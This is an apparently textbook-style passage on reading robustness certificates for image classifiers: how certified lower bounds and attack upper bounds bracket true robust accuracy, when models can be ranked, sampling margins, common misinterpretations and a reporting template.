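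RobustBench results suggest that such a large drop is unlikely for plain adversarially trained networks. The large corrections to AutoAttack's results were for networks with unusual components, such as MeanSparse's, while corrections for standard architectures are at most 0.13 percentage points. This evidence is limited because stronger attacks have not been tried on every network, and all known attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. Strong attacks also missed the examples planted in *SoundnessBench*.

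At 8/255, certifiable networks lose so much accuracy that they make sense mainly where someone needs an actual proof. At 2/255 the choice is closer, since the student network loses about 7 points of clean accuracy and 3 points under attack but allows proofs on 64 per cent of images. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to produce a proof for each new input while the system is running, whereas a Lipschitz-limited network returns a certified radius with every prediction.

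## What may be claimed from an interval

The bounds r_low and r_up settle some questions about a network's robustness and leave others open. For one input and a budget ε, there are three cases:

- If r_low ≥ ε, the prediction is robust. No perturbation of size ε or less changes it.
- If r_up ≤ ε, the prediction is not robust, and the attack's perturbation is a counterexample.
- If r_low < ε < r_up, the input is undecided.

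Suppose a verifier has certified a radius of 0.3 for the two-neuron network and an attack has found an adversarial example at 0.6. The prediction is then robust at ε = 0.2 and not robust at ε = 0.7. These bounds don't determine whether it is robust at ε = 0.4 or ε = 0.55. The true distance is 0.5, so the prediction is robust at 0.4 but not at 0.55, and a better verifier or attack could settle both cases without any change to the network.

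### From one input to a test set

The certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. The accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. Every certified image is robust, and every robust image survives the attack, so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

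Maleki and colleagues describe the goal of verification as narrowing this interval. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives an example with 1,000 MNIST digits and an adversarially trained network with three hidden layers. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the semidefinite relaxation proved that the error was at most 18 per cent, and PGD attacks caused an error of 9 per cent. The true robust accuracy on these digits is therefore between 82 and 91 per cent. The midpoint, 86.5 per cent, is no better an estimate than any other value in the range.

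Other evidence can suggest where in the interval the true value lies. After the PGD attack, the average remaining margin was 4.5 for certified digits but only 1.2 for uncertified ones. Raghunathan and colleagues infer that stronger attacks might break some of the uncertified digits. This is a good reason to attack those digits again, but the upper bound falls only if an attack succeeds.

### What a certificate covers

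A certificate applies to one classifier, one input, one norm and one radius. An ℓ∞ certificate of 0.1 for a photograph does not cover a small sticker, which changes a few pixels by much more than 0.1. As Raghunathan and colleagues point out, many successful attacks use changes that are visible but inconspicuous, or reword a text without altering its meaning. Nobody has a good mathematical model of such changes, so there is no radius to certify.

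*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) illustrates the problem of mismatched norms. Its detector uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, giving an ℓ2 certificate for the voting classifier. The attacks had ℓ∞ budgets of 0.05 and 0.15, and the paper compares the results with ℓ2 certificates of the same numerical radius. A perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be much larger than its ℓ∞ norm, so the certificates do not cover every permitted attack. The paper rightly presents the comparison as a consistency check, not a proof. It attributes a gap of up to 30 percentage points between the two figures to conservative certificates, but the attacks were computed on a different model, so a weak attack could explain the gap just as well.

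Certificates from randomised smoothing also hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent. Li and colleagues call this probabilistic verification. If none of 10,000 inputs were robust, a verifier with a 99.9 per cent guarantee could still certify up to ten of them on average.

A certificate also covers nearby inputs. If x0 has a certified radius r, any input at distance t < r from x0 has the same prediction and a certified radius of at least r − t, because the ball of radius r − t around it lies inside the certified ball. In the two-neuron network, the distance of 0.5 at (0, 0) implies a distance of at least 0.1 at (0.4, 0), where the true distance is 0.1. But two different photographs are normally much further apart than any certified radius, so a certificate for one gives no information about the other.

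### From a sample to new inputs

A claim about images outside the test set is statistical and requires the test images to be a random sample of the images it covers. For a share p measured on n images, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network that Melis and colleagues trained with AD-CERT has a certified accuracy of 65.08 per cent and an accuracy under attack of 68.39 per cent. With 10,000 images, both margins are about 0.9 percentage points, so a reasonable range for the robust accuracy on new images from the same source is 64.1 to 69.3 per cent. This range does not apply to images from a different source or to images that an adversary selects.

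Small samples support much weaker claims. Melis and colleagues list the certified accuracy of their adversarially trained teachers as approximately zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten images. Even if the verifier could certify 26 per cent of all images, it would fail on ten in a row one time in twenty. The CIFAR-10 entry is probably about right, since De Palma certified only 1.2 per cent of 500 images for a similar teacher at 2/255. But on TinyImageNet, De Palma certified 17.4 per cent for a teacher with the same type of architecture and the same budget. At that rate, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in seven.

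Bosman and colleagues compared certified radii on training and test images for 12 MNIST networks and found no significant difference. They concluded that the training images are enough to judge a network's overall robustness. But with 100 images in each group, their test detects a difference only if the two cumulative curves are at least about 19 percentage points apart at some radius. The result is compatible with equal robustness on both sets but does not establish it.

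### When two models can be ranked

Model A is more robust than model B at an input if A's lower bound is larger than B's upper bound, because then

r*(A) ≥ r_low(A) > r_up(B) ≥ r*(B).

The same reasoning works for averages over the same inputs. It does not use A's upper bound or B's lower bound, so it does not matter how loose they are.

Weng and colleagues published a table of average ℓ∞ bounds that can be used to compare undefended and adversarially trained MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer.

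| Network | Target class | Undefended, attack upper bound | Adversarially trained, certified lower bound | More robust on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | runner-up | 0.1037 | 0.1473 | trained |
| | random | 0.1484 | 0.1728 | trained |
| | least likely | 0.1777 | 0.2014 | trained |
| 4 layers | runner-up | 0.0864 | 0.0958 | trained |
| | random | 0.1303 | 0.1121 | not settled |
| | least likely | 0.1680 | 0.1290 | not settled |

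For random targets, the three-layer network's certified bound after adversarial training (0.17275) exceeds its attack bound before training (0.1484), so the average minimal adversarial distance must have increased. For the four-layer network, the certified bound after training (0.11209) is below the attack bound before training (0.1303), so the intervals overlap. Adversarial training probably made this network more robust too, but these bounds do not prove it.

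The second case could be settled by an attack that lowers the undefended network's average upper bound by 14 per cent, or by a verifier that raises the trained network's average lower bound by 16 per cent. CROWN's average certified radius was 21 per cent larger than Fast-Lin's on the undefended four-layer network, and a similar gain on the trained network would be enough.

The two columns come from separate tables, and their image samples may differ slightly because Weng and colleagues skipped misclassified images and adversarial training lowered test accuracy, from 98.5 to 97.3 per cent for the three-layer network and from 98.6 to 98.1 per cent for the four-layer one. The random targets may also differ. The effect is probably small, since Fast-Lin's average for the undefended three-layer network with random targets is 0.02211 in one table and 0.02216 in the other. That is a difference of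 0.2 per cent, compared with the trained network's lead of 16 per cent.

These are also distances to chosen classes, not r*. The average untargeted attack bound for the undefended three-layer network is 0.0993, but Weng and colleagues give no untargeted certificate for the trained network to compare it with.

A network with a larger average minimal adversarial distance than another may still have a smaller distance on some images. In Carlini and colleagues' exact measurements, adversarial training reduced the distance in seven of 35 cases. Bosman and colleagues found that the rank correlation between two networks' certified radii on the same test images averaged 0.39 and was as low as 0.13, so an image that is hard to attack on one network can be easy to attack on another.

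At a fixed budget, A is more robust than B on a test set if A's certified accuracy is higher than B's accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues' results for adversarially trained teachers and their certifiably trained students show how rarely this happens. The last column is the teacher's accuracy under attack minus the student's certified accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and ε | Teacher, under attack | Student, under attack | Student, certified | Teacher's largest possible lead |
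|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.44 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% | none |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 7.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 6.15 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 4.97 |

The bounds show which model is more robust only on MNIST at 0.3, where it is the student. Its lead is at least 0.15 percentage points, or 15 images in 10,000. Each figure has a sampling margin of about half a percentage point, so the order is certain for this test set but might not hold for new digits.

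In the other four rows, the teacher has higher accuracy under attack but the student has higher certified accuracy. The bounds don't prove either ranking, but they do limit how far the teacher can be ahead. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, the teacher's true robust accuracy can be at most 7.33 points higher than the student's.

Any such ranking applies to only one budget, and the order can reverse at another, as it did for two of Bosman and colleagues' MNIST networks.

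### Common errors

A failed attack does not prove robustness, though people sometimes treat it as proof. Raghunathan and colleagues recall a defence based on transforming inputs that other researchers broke after five days. They also discuss a convolutional MNIST network on which PGD achieved an error below 3 per cent. They write that it has so far withstood many attacks, but they treat its true robustness as an open question.

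The opposite mistake is to read a certified lower bound as the distance itself, or a failed certificate as a sign of vulnerability. For the adversarially trained network of Raghunathan and colleagues, a linear relaxation gave an upper bound of more than 90 per cent on the error at ε = 0.1. The semidefinite relaxation proved that the error was at most 18 per cent, so the linear bound was far above the network's actual error.

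An average certified radius is also easy to misread because it does not show how many images are certified at a given radius. Weng and colleagues trained their networks at ε = 0.3 and describe the resulting Fast-Lin bounds as close to that desired guarantee. The average bounds range from 0.10 to 0.20, and they do not establish whether any image is certified at 0.3.

A larger lower bound does not by itself show that a defence increased the true minimal distance. To show that, the new lower bound must exceed the undefended network's attack bound. Weng and colleagues write that the larger bounds after adversarial training validate the method, and for the three-layer network this test supports their conclusion. Defensive distillation also raised that network's average lower bound for random targets, from 0.02211 to 0.03827, but this is still far below the undefended network's attack bound of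 0.1484, so the true distance may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

Training can change how easy a network is to certify, so the ranking of networks can depend on the verifier. Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a one-hidden-layer network trained with Wong and Kolter's method to suit the linear relaxation.

| Network | Certified error, linear relaxation | Certified error, semidefinite relaxation |
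|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's training | 22% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | above 90% | 18% |

The first network looks far more robust under the linear relaxation, but the second looks slightly more robust under the semidefinite relaxation. Neither comparison proves which network is more robust, because both columns contain only upper bounds on the error. The linear relaxation suits the first network because only about 20 per cent of its hidden neurons are unstable for a typical input, compared with 75 per cent in another network of the same size trained with a different bound.

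### Attack results alone, or certificates alone

Reporting only attack results can be reasonable, because attacks work on networks of any size, while complete verifiers are too slow for large ones. Li and colleagues add that most incomplete verifiers cannot certify high robustness for networks with empirical defences such as adversarial training. Readers then learn little about such a network from a certified accuracy near zero, and may mistake it for a measurement of robustness. Real attackers also have to find their adversarial examples, so a strong public attack gives some idea of what they can do.

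An attack can only lower the upper bound, so without certificates every model's interval extends down to zero, and nobody can show that one model is more robust than another. Real attackers may also have better methods than the public ones. If certification isn't feasible, it is best to report the accuracy under a named attack, call it an upper limit on robust accuracy, and state that no useful certificate is available.

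The argument for reporting only certificates is that nothing else gives a guarantee. Melis and colleagues call certified accuracy the primary metric in research on certified training. If accuracy under attack is also reported, readers may count undecided images as robust.

Certificates are enough for someone who only needs to know which predictions are safe within ε, but not for judging or comparing networks, because a low certified accuracy can mean either a fragile network or a loose verifier. Attacks can also expose errors in the verifier, and they need not add much work. Melis and colleagues already run AutoAttack before any verifier so that they don't spend time trying to certify images that an attack has broken. It is therefore better to report both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, along with the undecided share.

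### A reporting template

The template below contains Melis and colleagues' results for the AD-CERT network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The four shares of images add up to 100 per cent, so a reader can recover both accuracies from them.

The second decimal place is not very reliable. Another table in the same paper gives 65.20 per cent certified and 68.38 per cent under attack for an AD-CERT network with the same clean accuracy, probably the same network evaluated again. Training from different random seeds adds further variation. At 8/255, three AD-CERT networks trained this way had a certified accuracy of 35.78 per cent, plus or minus 0.15.

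| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | CNN-7 with batch normalisation, trained with AD-CERT; one trained network |
| Images | CIFAR-10 test set, 10,000 images |
| Preprocessing | Normalisation by the dataset's mean and standard deviation |
| Norm and budget | ℓ∞, ε = 2/255, for pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Target | Any wrong class |
| Attack | AutoAttack |
| Verifier | IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN, then α,β-CROWN, each used only if the one before fails |
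| Time limits | 400 seconds for branch and bound, 1,000 seconds in total per image |
| Computation | About three days on graphics processors |
| Arithmetic | Floating point, without a separate bound on rounding errors |
| Misclassified without an attack | 20.79% |
| Broken by the attack | 10.82% |
| Undecided | 3.31% |
| Certified | 65.08% |
| Robust accuracy on these images | Between 65.08% and 68.39% |
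| Robust accuracy on new images from the same source | About 64.1% to 69.3%, allowing for sampling error |
| Interval ratio | Not measured, because the tests used only one budget |
| Supported claim | For 65.08% of the test images, no change of up to 2/255 per pixel makes the network's prediction wrong |
| Unsupported claims | The network is 68% robust; it is more robust than its teacher; it resists rotations or stickers |
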